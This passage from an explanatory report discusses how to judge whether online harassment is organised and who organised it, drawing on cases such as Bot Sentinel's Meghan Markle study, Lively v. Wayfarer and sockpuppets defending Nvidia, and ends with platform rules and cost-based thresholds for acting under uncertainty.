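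The articles no longer provide usable evidence that the app existed, though none of this shows that it was invented. Their removal also doesn't cast doubt on the abuse that women journalists in India had reported, which didn't depend on any particular app.

The case also shows why a spectacular document may be weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose investigators obtain a screenshot of the control panel in half of real campaigns, and someone forges one in 2% of cases where there is no campaign. The likelihood ratio is then 25, however damning the screenshot looks. At a base rate of 1 in 100, the chance that the campaign is real is about 20%. More detail in the screenshot strengthens the evidence only if a forger would have trouble inventing it.

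The Wire, as quoted by Talking Biz News, concluded that independent experts should check complex technical evidence before publication, even when it comes from someone in the newsroom. Such a check lowers the chance that a forgery gets through. Under Bayes' rule, reducing that chance from 2% to 0.1% would raise the ratio from 25 to 500.

### When a few accounts write most of the posts

Many public claims about harassment rest on the finding that a tiny share of accounts produced a large share of the hostility. A few people write most of what appears on social media anyway, so this imbalance doesn't prove that someone is organising the accounts.

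Bot Sentinel, a company that tracks abusive Twitter accounts, examined 114,000 tweets for its report *Twitter Hate Accounts Targeting Harry and Meghan, Duke and Duchess of Sussex* (2021). It picked out 55 "primary" accounts that posted about little except the couple, plus 28 that mainly amplified the primary accounts, and attributed about 70% of the hateful content to these two groups.

Bot Sentinel attributed 70% of the "original and derivative" hate content to 83 accounts with the help of their 187,631 followers, which doesn't mean that the 83 accounts wrote 70% of it. The published report doesn't explain what counted as derivative or how much the 83 accounts wrote themselves. If an account posts an insult and a thousand followers repeat it, the 70% may include all the repeats, although most of those followers could be angry people acting on their own.

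Bot Sentinel also estimated that the accounts could have reached 17 million users. Potential reach counts people who might have seen a post, and it means little unless we also know how much other material those people saw. Knowledge at Wharton's *What Public Discourse Gets Wrong About Social Media Misinformation* gives an example from the 2016 American election, when posts by Russian trolls reached up to 126 million Americans on Facebook but made up only about 0.004% of what Americans saw in their news feeds.

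The company reported that at least one account was openly recruiting people to join in. This is better evidence than its ratio, because recruiting helps distinguish an organised campaign from a pile-on. The company found very little automation. Its chief executive, Christopher Bouzy, also argued that hostile tweets would not have dropped so sharply after publication if they had been organic, according to Newser's *Hateful Tweets About Meghan Were Coordinated, Report Says*. That argument is weak, because sincere critics might also go quiet after a company names them publicly and Twitter starts suspending accounts. Twitter suspended four of the 55 accounts but found no sign of "widespread coordination", Newser also reports.

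A similar claim about Taylor Swift appeared in December 2025. GUDEA, a startup that tracks how damaging stories spread online, studied posts from the two weeks after she released an album in October. Some posts accused her of using Nazi symbols or secretly supporting Donald Trump's movement. GUDEA concluded that 3.77% of accounts drove 28% of the conversation, according to Rolling Stone India's *Taylor Swift's Last Album Sparked Bizarre Accusations of Nazism*.

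Several studies show how concentrated posting is in data that weren't chosen to study a particular campaign. Pew Research Center (2019) linked American adults' survey answers to their Twitter accounts, and later repeated the study. Courthouse News reported on a separate Pew analysis of tweets about national politics. *Disproportionate Voices* (Kim and Noh, 2025) covers 260 million comments on Naver News, South Korea's largest news platform. *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content* (Lee, Neumann and colleagues, 2025) uses Reddit data.

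| Source | Group of accounts | What they wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, 2019 | Most active 10% | 80% of tweets by US adults |
| Pew Research Center, 2021 | Most active 25% | 97% of tweets by US adults |
| Courthouse News | 6% who tweeted most about politics | 73% of tweets on national politics |
| Kim and Noh | Most active 10% | 50% of news comments |
| Lee and colleagues | 3.1% who had posted severely toxic comments | 33% of all Reddit content |
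| GUDEA's Swift data | 3.77% it considered inauthentic | 28% of the conversation |

GUDEA's figure looks ordinary compared with those from the other studies. The comparison is rough, because the other studies cover longer periods and whole platforms, and concentration tends to rise with the length of a study. Testing the claim properly would require measuring concentration in two weeks of arguments about another star's album.

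Digitpatrox's *A vague study on Nazi bots created chaos*, a repost of an article from The Verge, gives GUDEA's totals as 24,679 posts from 18,213 users. If "28% of the conversation" means 28% of the posts, then about 690 suspect accounts wrote 6,900 posts, or ten each. The other 17,500 or so accounts wrote about 17,800, or 1.01 each, so almost all of them would have posted exactly once. The suspect group would then include nearly everyone who posted more than once, which fans often do during a quarrel. GUDEA may have measured the conversation in some other way, but it published no detailed method.

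GUDEA's definition of inauthentic accounts included those that repeat identical messages at scale or post in automated patterns. Such accounts post a lot almost by definition, so their high share of the posts is partly due to how GUDEA chose them. The company also found a large overlap with accounts that had attacked the actor Blake Lively, which could point to a network for hire or to people who enjoy celebrity feuds. The second of two peaks in activity came after Swift began selling a necklace that some people thought resembled an SS symbol, and the necklace would have set off real arguments as well.

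GUDEA was more cautious than many people who shared its findings. It considered most users typical and treated complaints about cultural appropriation in Swift's lyrics as authentic. It didn't know who was behind the suspect accounts. Some of Swift's critics, including Black women who had called certain lyrics racist, understandably took the coverage as an accusation that they were bots.

Hostility is often concentrated too. Kim and Noh found that frequent commenters were significantly more likely to write hostile comments, and when they checked for repetitive, bot-like accounts, they found only a small number. A few angry people who comment often can therefore dominate a discussion without an organiser. But Blumer and Kleinberg (2024), in *Tracking Patterns in Toxicity and Antisocial Behavior Over User Lifetimes*, found that while the most active users were the most toxic on Reddit, the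 least active were the most toxic on Wikipedia. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024) also reports that a significant fraction of Twitter users had posted something highly toxic.

The choice of cut-off can change the result more than tenfold. Lee and colleagues used a program that scores comments for toxicity from 0 to 1. With a cut-off of 0.9, 3.1% of Reddit accounts had posted at least one severely toxic comment. At 0.8 it was 13.9%, and at 0.5 it was 33.1%. Someone could therefore make hostility look like the work of a tiny minority by raising the cut-off.

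Concentration is an especially poor guide to a slow campaign. Pell's 41 replies came from 34 accounts, so no account can have sent more than eight. An organiser who wants to stay hidden would spread the replies out like this, but the same pattern would appear if many people in a town were each annoyed once.

### Sincere belief and real persecution

Some people are mistakenly certain that a large group is persecuting them. In *Complaints of group-stalking ("gang-stalking")* (2015), psychologist Lorraine Sheridan and forensic psychiatrist David James studied anonymous questionnaires from 1,040 self-described stalking victims. They compared the 128 (12.3%) who reported stalking by an organised group with 128 randomly chosen respondents who reported a single stalker.

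Sheridan and James judged all 128 complaints of group stalking likely to be delusional, compared with 3.9% of the complaints about individuals. The people who reported groups also had more symptoms of depression and trauma, and the experience had done more damage to their work and social lives. Sheridan and James took this suffering seriously and recommended early referral to psychiatric services.

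If none of the 128 complaints was real, the usual statistical estimate is that at most about 2.3% of similar complaints are real. That estimate assumes that the respondents were typical and the researchers made no mistakes, and neither is certain. People chose whether to answer the questionnaire. It was anonymous, so the researchers had to judge from written answers, without interviewing or examining anyone or investigating what had happened. A true account of an unusually elaborate operation can sound delusional on paper, as would an accurate complaint from the woman whose flat Stasi officers kept entering to move her things.

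The study is also about people who say that an organised group is stalking them. Suspecting that twelve accounts belong to one retired builder is a much smaller claim, and the figure of 128 out of 128 shouldn't be used as a base rate for it.

Ina and David Steiner were right that they were being harassed, although the police doubted them at first. Jim Baugh, who ran eBay's campaign against them, was just as certain of a plot against the company, but his own analysts found no evidence of one.

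Certainty is therefore close to useless as evidence, because people who are being harassed and people who wrongly believe they are can both feel certain. Its likelihood ratio is near 1. Distress is a similarly poor guide, since real harassment and a false belief in it both cause fear and sleeplessness. Sheridan and James found greater distress among the people whose complaints they considered delusional, so severe distress can't confirm a campaign. It can't count against one either, because organisers sometimes aim to make the target look unstable.

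The two possibilities can also overlap. A person with a delusional illness can have a real stalker, and a real target who has been frightened for months may start to count unrelated bad luck as harassment. An investigator can offer Pell help with her distress without deciding whether she is right, and can check her claims one at a time. For example, the bookseller may be able to check her belief that one person wrote all nine reviews of her history book.

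## Tracing a campaign to its organiser

Suppose the bookseller finds that one customer wrote all nine reviews of Joan Pell's history book. Pell would then know that the reviews were connected, but the customer might have used a false name or been paid by somebody else to write them. Identifying who organised a campaign is called attribution, and it takes different evidence from showing that the campaign exists.

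If Pell claims that a housing developer is running a campaign against her, she is claiming that hostility rose above her baseline, that some of the accounts acted together, and that the developer organised them. Monthly counts can support the first claim, and a comparison with control accounts can support the second. Neither helps much to show that the developer organised the accounts, because the counts and timing could look the same whoever was responsible.

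An investigator may also establish these things in a different order. For example, an investigator who finds the developer's invoices could know that he bought a campaign without knowing which accounts took part or whether hostility rose.

Each step in tracing a campaign to its organiser adds doubt. Suppose Pell's analyst is 95% sure that twelve accounts act together. If they do, she is 70% sure that a certain marketing firm runs them, and if it does, she is 40% sure that the developer hired it to attack Pell. The probability that all three claims are true is 0.95 × 0.70 × 0.40, or about 27%. A newspaper that reported the 95% and named the developer in the same sentence would badly mislead its readers.

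### Who holds the evidence

Nobody normally has all the records that an attribution needs.

| Holder | Records | What they can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers and other readers | Public posts, profiles and archived pages | Which accounts share wording, timing and targets |
| Platforms | Logins, devices, phone numbers and payments | Whether one person or office controls several accounts |
| AI providers | Prompts and usage | Whether one user wrote posts for many accounts, and sometimes why |
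| Organisers, contractors and clients | Messages, contracts and invoices | Who asked for the work and who paid |

Courts can order people to hand over messages and contracts, and insiders sometimes leak them. The eBay case depended on such records, as do the allegations against the 912 group.

Evidence from several organisations helped trace a 2024 campaign. Researchers had found fake accounts that sent American politicians messages about the United Nations agency for Palestinian refugees. Meta then removed more than 500 Facebook accounts and linked the network to Stoic, an Israeli political marketing firm, according to DFRLab's *Sockpuppet network impersonating Americans and Canadians amplifies pro-Israel narratives on X* (2024). OpenAI found that the network had used its tools to write content. The New York Times, the newspaper Haaretz and FakeReporter, an Israeli group that investigates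 disinformation, reported that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs had funded the campaign.

NPR (2024) reported that outsiders also found a clue in the public source code of the campaign's websites, which referred to "stoico" (the firm's internet domain) and to a user whose name resembled that of a Stoic co-founder. A forger could have put those names in the code to frame the firm, but would have had much more trouble fooling Meta and OpenAI, which each looked at records that outsiders couldn't edit. The evidence for the ministry's role is of a different kind, because a platform's login records don't show who paid the firm. The minister denied the allegation.

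Outsiders usually have to take a platform's findings on trust. In August 2026, X announced that it had uncovered 200,000 suspected Chinese inauthentic accounts (Nitzberg, 2026, *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging*). About 200 of them, or 0.1%, had posted in ways that could manipulate the American debate about AI and energy. X is in a good position to know who controls its accounts, but readers can't judge how sure it is about China without seeing its evidence. The announcement also isn't evidence that most opponents of data centres are Chinese bots.

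AI providers may have no record of an organiser who uses open-source AI. The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* reports that groups in China, Iran and Israel used such AI to run thousands of bots.

Researchers can sometimes get further by examining an operation's websites and servers. The Citizen Lab's *BlackCore’s Influence Operations for Hire* (2026) used this evidence to identify a campaign by BlackCore, an Israeli company that sells influence operations. The company had been training government employees in Angola, and the course included a supervised operation. An investigator who had identified the company would still need to find out who chose the targets, since BlackCore, the trainees and the government that employed them could each have been involved.

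### What researchers can now obtain

After Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, the company stopped adding to its public data on influence operations, and in 2023 it ended the free access that academics had relied on to collect posts. In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that many journalists used to follow public posts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta offers a replacement to approved academic and non-profit researchers, which leaves out most newsrooms.

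Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to some data from platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers apply to the platform for posts and other information that anyone can see. They can come from universities or non-profit groups, but they must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and keep the data secure. Platforms don't always cooperate. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for several breaches of the act, including failing to give researchers proper access to public data.

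Data that the public can't see are harder to get. The researcher has to belong to a research organisation and apply to a national regulator, the Digital Services Coordinator. If the regulator approves the project, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that releasing them would seriously endanger security or confidential information. Researchers have been able to apply since the detailed rules took effect on October 29, 2025. A team could in principle ask for data showing which hostile accounts had shared a device, with codes in place of names, or how often suspensions of journalists' accounts followed a burst of complaints.

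The law would help Pell only indirectly. Researchers may use the data only to study "systemic risks" in the EU, such as threats to elections or fundamental rights, and the platforms' efforts to reduce them. A university studying attacks on local reporters might include her, but it would be looking for patterns across many people. To get the name of whoever reported her account, she will normally need the police or a court.

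### Lively v. Wayfarer

A lawsuit between two actors gave the public an unusual look at messages between publicists. Blake Lively starred in and produced *It Ends With Us*, a 2024 film that her co-star Justin Baldoni directed. In her *Second Amended Complaint* (2025), Lively alleges that Baldoni and his company, Wayfarer Studios, punished her for reporting sexual harassment on set. She accuses them of hiring publicists and digital specialists for a covert, well-funded campaign to "bury" and "destroy" people who challenged Baldoni.

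Those she sued included the crisis publicist Melissa Nathan, Nathan's firm The Agency Group PR, and Baldoni's publicist, Jennifer Abel. She also sued Jed Wallace, a contractor who she alleges helped the others manipulate social media. Baldoni and the others denied running a smear campaign.

Lively's best evidence was the planning messages, many of which she obtained by subpoena from Jonesworks, Abel's former employer. In one message, which The New York Times published in December 2024, Nathan told Abel "we can bury anyone". Judge Lewis Liman later cited August 2024 messages in which a press aide to Baldoni discussed "amplifying" a video that criticised Lively. Liman thought these messages could indicate a coordinated effort to punish her, according to Particle News' *Judge narrows Blake Lively case against Justin Baldoni*.

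Baldoni's lawyer, Bryan Freedman, replied in December 2024 that the publicists had only done normal scenario planning and had taken no proactive steps. By his account, the backlash was organic. This was a serious possibility, because some people sincerely disliked how Lively promoted a film about domestic violence that summer. According to Particle News, the defence also argued that Baldoni had worked lawfully to protect his reputation.

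The messages are much better evidence of intent than anything Pell has, but they don't resolve this dispute. Publicists about to attack Lively might have written them, but so might publicists who made a plan, boasted to a client about what they could do, and then found that the public had turned against her without their help. The word "amplifying" is more awkward for the defence because it suggests action. But the people who saw an amplified video and posted insults might have been sincere, which would make the backlash partly organised and partly organic.

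To close the gap, an investigator would need to connect the publicists or Wallace to particular accounts, then estimate how much hostility Lively would have met anyway. Analysing the accounts alone can do only part of this. For example, GUDEA found that some accounts attacking Taylor Swift had also attacked Lively, but that doesn't identify a client.

Some records may no longer exist. The requests before Liman (2026) in *Opinion and Order* included a motion by Lively to sanction the Wayfarer side for spoliation, which means destroying or failing to keep evidence. Jonesworks had filed a similar motion against Abel. A motion is only an accusation, and any lost messages may or may not have been incriminating.

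On April 2, 2026, Liman dismissed ten of Lively's 13 claims, including harassment, defamation and conspiracy, according to Bloomberg Government's *Blake Lively-Justin Baldoni Case Is an Employer Cautionary Tale* (2026). He let the claims for retaliation, aiding and abetting retaliation, and breach of contract proceed. Liman ruled that Lively couldn't sue for sexual harassment because she was an independent contractor, as ABA Journal's *Blake Lively's sexual harassment claims against Justin Baldoni face legal setback* explains, so those claims failed for reasons unrelated to the online posts. The same ruling allowed a jury to consider whether the publicists had helped Wayfarer to retaliate, so the dismissal of the conspiracy claim was not a finding that nobody had coordinated anything.

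The remaining claims were against Wayfarer, The Agency Group PR and the company set up to make the film. Baldoni was no longer personally a defendant, and Wallace wasn't one either, although Lively's account of how the campaign worked online depended heavily on him. Michigan Public's *Blake Lively's sexual harassment claims against Justin Baldoni tossed out* (2026) gave May 18 as the trial date.

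The two sides settled, so no jury reached a verdict. When Liman let the retaliation claims go forward, he decided only that a reasonable jury could find for Lively. A June 2026 ruling on legal fees was not a verdict on the campaign, and neither was the earlier dismissal of Baldoni's countersuit, which had accused Lively and her husband, Ryan Reynolds, of defamation and extortion.

No court decided whether the backlash was organic, whether anyone working for Wayfarer ran or paid for hostile accounts, which accounts those might have been, or how much of the backlash would have happened anyway.

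### The accounts that defended Nvidia

An investigation in November 2026 started with the accounts. Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers* identified more than 400 apparent sockpuppets (false identities) on X, Bluesky and Reddit. Since November 2025 they had posted thousands of times, generally in favour of Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, and against limits on selling its chips to China. Model Republic belongs to The Midas Project, a group that scrutinises AI companies, and isn't neutral. But it linked to archived copies of many of the posts, so readers can check them.

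The accounts' most frequent target was Chris McGuire, a former American security official who argues for tighter export controls. Together, dozens of them sent him more than 100 replies in about a year, or roughly two a week. In August one told him that he was "incredibly loud but no substance". McGuire's experience is closer to Pell's than most documented cases are. Anyone who argues in public about trade with China should expect some rude replies, so one every few days is easy to attribute to the subject. The accounts also insulted members of Congress from both parties, and one called Senator Elizabeth Warren "pure evil".

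Several kinds of evidence connect the accounts. Early that month the Financial Times had reported that American intelligence believed Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had had an affair with a Chinese spy. Dozens of the accounts defended him, and six used nearly the same words to argue that he had already ruled out sending Nvidia's newest chips to China. One account posted the same reply to a congresswoman three times in eight minutes. The repeated reply is poor evidence of coordination, since an angry person acting alone might do the same, but six people are less likely to choose such similar words independently.

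The accounts' other interests are stronger evidence. Most claimed to be ordinary Americans, such as day traders or a nurse's aide, yet the network also promoted the Rapid Support Forces, one side in Sudan's civil war. Nvidia has many sincere admirers, many of them shareholders, but very few would be expected to campaign for a Sudanese militia as well. Each account that did both makes the innocent explanation harder to believe.

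X listed about 80% of the accounts as being in the United States, but warned that the location might be inaccurate for nearly all of those. The warning suggests that they were using a VPN or something similar. Many honest people use VPNs, so the warning on any one account means little. But if only a small share of comparable accounts had the warning, chance would be an unlikely explanation for seeing it on nearly all of the US-listed ones. X's location labels are also imprecise, as The Insider found when it reported on supposed American patriots whose accounts were run from Southeast Asia.

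Model Republic traces the network to an Israeli influence operation that claims to have gone out of business. The Washington Post also examined about 400 accounts. An Israeli newspaper had previously linked some of them to a firm named Koios, according to Mark's (2026) short summary of the Post's findings in *Jensen's affair with a woman suspected of spying for China*.

The newspaper Haaretz investigated a campaign to improve the image of Serbia's president, Aleksandar Vučić. BGNES's *Netanyahu's associates polish the image of Aleksandar Vucic's regime for a fee* reports its findings. Many of the accounts had been created on the same dates, and the same fake profiles followed most of them. Haaretz also obtained leaked planning documents from 2022, tied to the email addresses of two advisers to Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. The advisers' company devised the messages, and Koios,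 which describes itself as a fraud prevention firm, ran the false profiles.

This is fairly good evidence that the accounts have a history with Koios, but the earlier investigation covered only some of the 400 accounts, and the rest are linked to the firm by their resemblance to those. The documents were also four years old by the time the accounts defended Huang. If Koios really has closed, a former employee could have kept the passwords, or somebody could have bought the accounts. Investigators would need records of recent logins or payments to rule out either possibility.

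Nobody has publicly shown who the client was. An Nvidia spokesperson told The Midas Project that the company had recently learned of the accounts and had been trying to identify their source, so far without success. No published evidence contradicts this. Mark cautions that the link to Koios doesn't establish that Israel was behind the campaign, and a firm's nationality is weak evidence of who its customers are. Haaretz, for example, had connected the same circle of companies with work for Serbia and Qatar.

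### Where each chain is weakest

The evidence in the two cases is strong in nearly opposite places.

| Link | Lively v. Wayfarer | Accounts that defended Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Hostility rose | Strong: both sides accept that there was a backlash | Weak: the replies to McGuire have no baseline |
| Accounts acted together | Weak: an overlap with other celebrity disputes | Strong: shared wording and an unlikely mix of causes |
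| A named party ran the accounts | Alleged, and never decided | Moderate: earlier reporting tied some accounts to Koios |
| A named client ordered it | Moderate: messages show planning, but the parties dispute what followed | None published |

Lively could name the people she suspected and quote their messages, but she needed to connect them firmly to the posts. Model Republic could show readers the posts, but it had no contract, invoice or message from a client. More of the same evidence wouldn't help much in either case. Further texts about burying people wouldn't identify an account, and Model Republic could find more sockpuppets without learning who the customer was.

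A court can also fill one gap more easily than the other, because a judge can order a publicist to produce messages only after someone knows whom to sue. McGuire probably couldn't have subpoenaed an unnamed client.

### Benefiting from a campaign

People who can't find the organiser often ask who benefits. This is a reasonable way to list suspects but a bad way to choose among them. A developer who would profit from Pell's silence would profit just as much if a rival builder, a loyal employee or an angry landowner were attacking her. His interest makes him a more likely organiser than someone with no reason to care, but no more likely than those three.

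Nvidia gains from looser export controls, but so do its shareholders, its suppliers and the companies that would resell its chips. An influence firm might also run a campaign unpaid to impress a possible customer. Nobody has shown that any of these is involved, and the list could be much longer.

A second investigation, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, found more than 80 influencers who had probably taken money to promote articles favourable to the AI industry. *Influencers were paid to back Donald Trump's Nvidia AI chip export* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts their combined following at 14 million. They were real people using their own names, and the organiser appears to have been Urban Legend, an American marketing company, not Koios. One influencer's post was labelled as an advertisement and mentioned Build American AI, a political group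 with ties to OpenAI's president. Because the two operations had a common beneficiary, an investigator could easily have attributed every pro-Nvidia post to one organiser. That would have mixed up two sets of evidence and might have led the investigator to blame both operations on the wrong client.

Even when a contractor is well documented, investigators may not be able to identify the client. Dragan Đilas, a former mayor of Belgrade, faced dozens of news stories about a fortune he had supposedly hidden abroad. The bank accounts were fake, according to *Israeli Disinformation Expert Linked to Faked Bank Accounts in Serbian Smear Campaign*, published by KRIK and the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP). One was supposedly at Deutsche Bank in Mauritius, where the bank had no branch at the time. Two sources told OCCRP that an Israeli contractor named Tal Hanan was behind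 the operation, but it remained unclear who had hired him, according to the same article. Đilas's political opponents plainly benefited, but that isn't enough evidence to name one of them as the client.

Hiring a firm is also different from ordering what it did. A developer might pay a publicist to "improve the conversation" about a housing estate and never ask how. The publicist might pass the job to a freelancer, who decides to invent twelve residents and insult Pell. The developer's money would have paid for the insults, but his invoice would prove only that he bought publicity. To show that he ordered an attack, an investigator would need his instructions, progress reports that he read, or a further payment he made after learning what the freelancer was doing.

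### False trails

Some clues about an organiser are only rumours. After strikes on data centres belonging to Yandex, a Russian internet company, posts spread online claiming that the attacks had silenced Russian bots that supported nationalist parties in the West. Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* found no notable decline in activity. Such a decline would have been decent evidence of a Russian organiser, but many of the people who shared the claim apparently never checked whether it had happened.

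Real silences are more informative. When Israel attacked Iran on June 13, 2025, about 1,300 fake profiles posing as British users stopped posting for 16 days, according to The Times of Israel's *Report claims to expose Iran-backed bots targeting UK that went dark*. Cyabra, the Israeli company that found them, took this as a sign of Iranian backing. Operators in Britain would have had little reason to stop on that date, so the gap is good evidence that somebody in Iran was involved. It is weaker evidence that the Iranian government was involved, since a war can also interrupt a private contractor's work. An analyst should also ask how many other networks the company was watching.

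Other false trails are deliberate. Alethea, a company that tracks online disinformation, describes a network that spread claims that Ukraine was secretly behind well-known Russian influence operations. One video carried Microsoft's branding and attributed this view to Eliot Higgins, the founder of the investigative group Bellingcat. At least 420 X accounts created in batches helped spread such material. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts posing as a fake Israeli think tank* describes another case, in which a reader who believed the stated source would have blamed the wrong country.

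An investigator should therefore give more weight to clues that are hard to fake. If one of the letters to Pell's editor carries the name of the residents' association, anybody could have put it there, including somebody who wanted Pell to quarrel with the association. A payment from the association's bank account would be much harder to forge. Spelling mistakes, slang and posting hours fall in between, because an organiser can imitate them for a while but may slip over a year.

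## What platforms, journalists and targets can do under uncertainty

Joan Pell may never find out who organised the hostility against her, or whether anybody did. She, her editor and the platform still have to decide how to respond, and how sure they need to be depends on what they plan to do. The platform does little damage if it hides a few harmless replies from her, but her newspaper could ruin a developer by wrongly accusing him of paying people to insult Pell.

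### The costs of the two mistakes

Let p be the probability that a campaign exists. C_false is the harm done by acting when there is no campaign. C_missed is the harm done by failing to act when there is one, counting only the harm that acting would have prevented. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, and doing nothing has an expected cost of p × C_missed. Acting is the better choice when its expected cost is lower, which happens when:

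p > C_false / (C_false + C_missed)

Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so nobody has to assign an absolute value to the harm an insult does. The costs in this table are invented.

| Action | C_false | C_missed | Act when p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit replies to Pell for a month | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| Suspend the twelve suspect accounts | 20 | 5 | 80% |
| Publish that the developer organised the attacks | 95 | 5 | 95% |

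If Pell limits replies, some residents with sincere complaints can't reply to her for a month, though they can still complain elsewhere. If she leaves replies open and there is a campaign, she gets another month of insults. Someone who considers the month of insults nine times as bad as blocking those residents' replies should limit replies even if a campaign is fairly unlikely.

Twelve real residents could lose their contacts and years of posts if their accounts are suspended. If the accounts are fake, suspending them helps Pell only until the organiser opens new ones, so C_missed is low. A newspaper can delay publishing a true accusation, but it can't easily undo publishing a false one.

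The probability also has to be for the claim that the decision depends on. A platform deciding whether to suspend an account needs the probability that that account took part. In Pote and colleagues' more realistic test, 30% of the accounts their model flagged were ordinary users, so a flagged account would on average have a 70% chance of having taken part, which is below the 80% threshold. For the accusation, p is the probability that the developer ordered the attacks, which was only 27% in the earlier example.

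Platforms also have options between doing nothing and suspending an account. X can lock an account until its owner supplies a phone number or solves a puzzle. A real resident loses a minute or two, while someone running twelve accounts may have to find twelve phone numbers. Locking a real resident's account by mistake does very little harm, so X could reasonably do this on weak evidence.

Meta shifted the balance between wrongly removing posts and missing abuse when it relaxed its moderation in early 2025. The company said it had halved its enforcement errors, but bullying and harassment on Facebook rose, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. A report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that threats to American lawmakers also rose after the change, according to AFP's *Watchdog* (2026). Meta replied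 that hateful conduct had not become more prevalent during 2025, but its rules treat hateful conduct and threats as separate categories, so the reply doesn't settle whether threats rose.

### What the rules forbid

Under its *Bullying and Harassment* policy, Meta removes "directed mass harassment" in two situations. The first is when the target belongs to a group at heightened risk of harm offline. Meta's list of these groups includes human rights defenders, election officials and dissidents, but not journalists. The second is when people harass anyone through "personal surfaces", such as an inbox or profile, with content that would break the rules on private individuals or that attacks a protected characteristic, such as race. Pell would probably have to rely on the second.

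Meta also disables accounts that engage in mass harassment as part of a state-linked or "adversarial" network. Meta needs extra information or context to enforce any of these rules, so a moderator who sees only one rude reply is unlikely to apply them.

Meta forbids people from using inauthentic accounts to harass or silence others by misusing its reporting systems. An older version of the rule banned such misuse without mentioning fake accounts. Under the current wording, residents who file false mass reports under their own names might not break this particular rule.

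X distinguishes organising from deceiving more clearly. Its *Authenticity* (2025) policy expressly allows people to coordinate authentically to support or oppose a cause, so the residents' association could ask its members to criticise Pell. The policy forbids using several accounts to engage with the same posts and limits each person to ten accounts. The retired builder with twelve accounts would break both rules, although X might let him choose one to keep.

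Without proof that one person runs the accounts, X's other rules are hard to apply to a slow campaign. X's *Abuse and Harassment* (2024) policy covers several malicious posts in a short period, continuous malicious replies, and accounts dedicated to harassing someone. The 34 accounts replied to Pell barely more than once each, so few would fit any of these descriptions. The policy also bans inciting others to harass a person, but a moderator would need to find the incitement.

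X has a similar difficulty with false reports. It prohibits filing them in large numbers and encouraging others to misuse the reporting system to get someone restricted. X's *Misuse of Reporting Features Policy* (2023) defines a large number partly by how many reports each account usually sends. Thirty people who each file one false report could therefore escape notice unless X finds the message that recruited them.

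On decentralised social networks, the volunteers who run each server set its rules. IFTAS offers them model rules that forbid inciting others to harass someone and set penalties, up to a permanent ban, for joining "coordinated harassment (dogpiling)". But IFTAS's description of dogpiling includes crowds that may not be coordinated. A moderator could sensibly penalise abusive messages from such a crowd, but shouldn't treat its size as proof that somebody organised it.

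### What enforcement figures cover

The platforms' published figures give little idea of how often they catch a campaign like the one Pell suspects. Meta says it has publicly reported removing more than 200 networks since 2017, but that total combines influence operations and espionage with mass reporting and brigading, its term for coordinated harassment. In 2022 Meta announced that it had removed a brigading network in India and a mass-reporting network in Indonesia, according to ITPro's *Meta clamps down on South Asian cyber espionage operations involving Facebook*.

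Neither activity is among the five threat areas in Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026). Meta doesn't announce every removal, so it may still be acting against them. The August report describes about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts mass-produced in Pakistan. Meta believes the makers were storing them until they were old enough to look established. If so, an organiser could buy accounts that would pass a simple check for new profiles.

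Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the precision of its enforcement at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, so roughly one Facebook removal in eleven was a mistake. These are averages across many kinds of content, and harassment is probably harder to judge than nudity. Meta's figure for the prevalence of harassment includes only cases that reviewers can recognise without a deeper understanding of context, so it would miss most of the replies in a slow campaign.

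X received about 69 million user reports of abuse and harassment in the second half of 2024, according to its *Global Transparency Report*. That was 38% of all reports, excluding those for spam and platform manipulation. In the first half of that year, X suspended about 1.1 million accounts for abuse and harassment and removed or labelled 2.6 million posts. X warns that these numbers may include false positives, and they also exclude abuse that X missed.

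*X suspends 800m accounts in one year* (Milmo, 2026) reports a much larger total. X told British MPs about 800 million suspensions connected with attempted manipulation. That shows how common fake accounts are, but an account that promoted a cryptocurrency would count the same as one that insulted Pell. X also trains its abuse-detection model on violations it has already caught, so the model may do worse on mild insults that moderators have usually let through.

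### Help that needs no proof of coordination

Facebook consulted outsiders in 2021 while preparing its mass-harassment rules. Facebook's *Brigading & Mass Harassment* (2021) records their view that coordinated attacks could do more far-reaching damage than organic harassment, though some warned that the company would struggle to tell the two apart. Facebook was considering a policy based on the attack's impact. That makes sense for protective measures, because a target may need relief from a hundred insults whether or not anybody coordinated them.

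Facebook's *Advancing Our Policies on Online Bullying and Harassment* (2021) lists three Instagram tools that already offer some of that relief without requiring Pell to accuse anyone. Restrict hides a person's comments from everyone else unless the account owner approves them. Hidden Words filters messages and comments that contain chosen terms, so Pell could add "bought and paved for". Limits temporarily hides contact from people who don't follow her or have only recently started to.

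Platforms can also guard against false reports without finding out who is behind them. Gazia, Hubbard and colleagues (2024), in *Proactive Blocking through the Automated Identification of Likely Harassers*, interviewed six Kashmiri activists about abuse from Hindu nationalists. Three described suspensions after mass reporting on Twitter. The platform asked for identification, such as a driving licence, which they feared could expose them to the Indian government. Two interviewees proposed, among other changes, ending automatic bans for mass-reported accounts.

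When reports about one account suddenly increase, the platform could pause automatic penalties and have a person read the posts first. This is a good approach because the number of complaints doesn't change a post's content. The main drawback is a delay when the reports are right, so reviewers should put these cases at the front of the queue.

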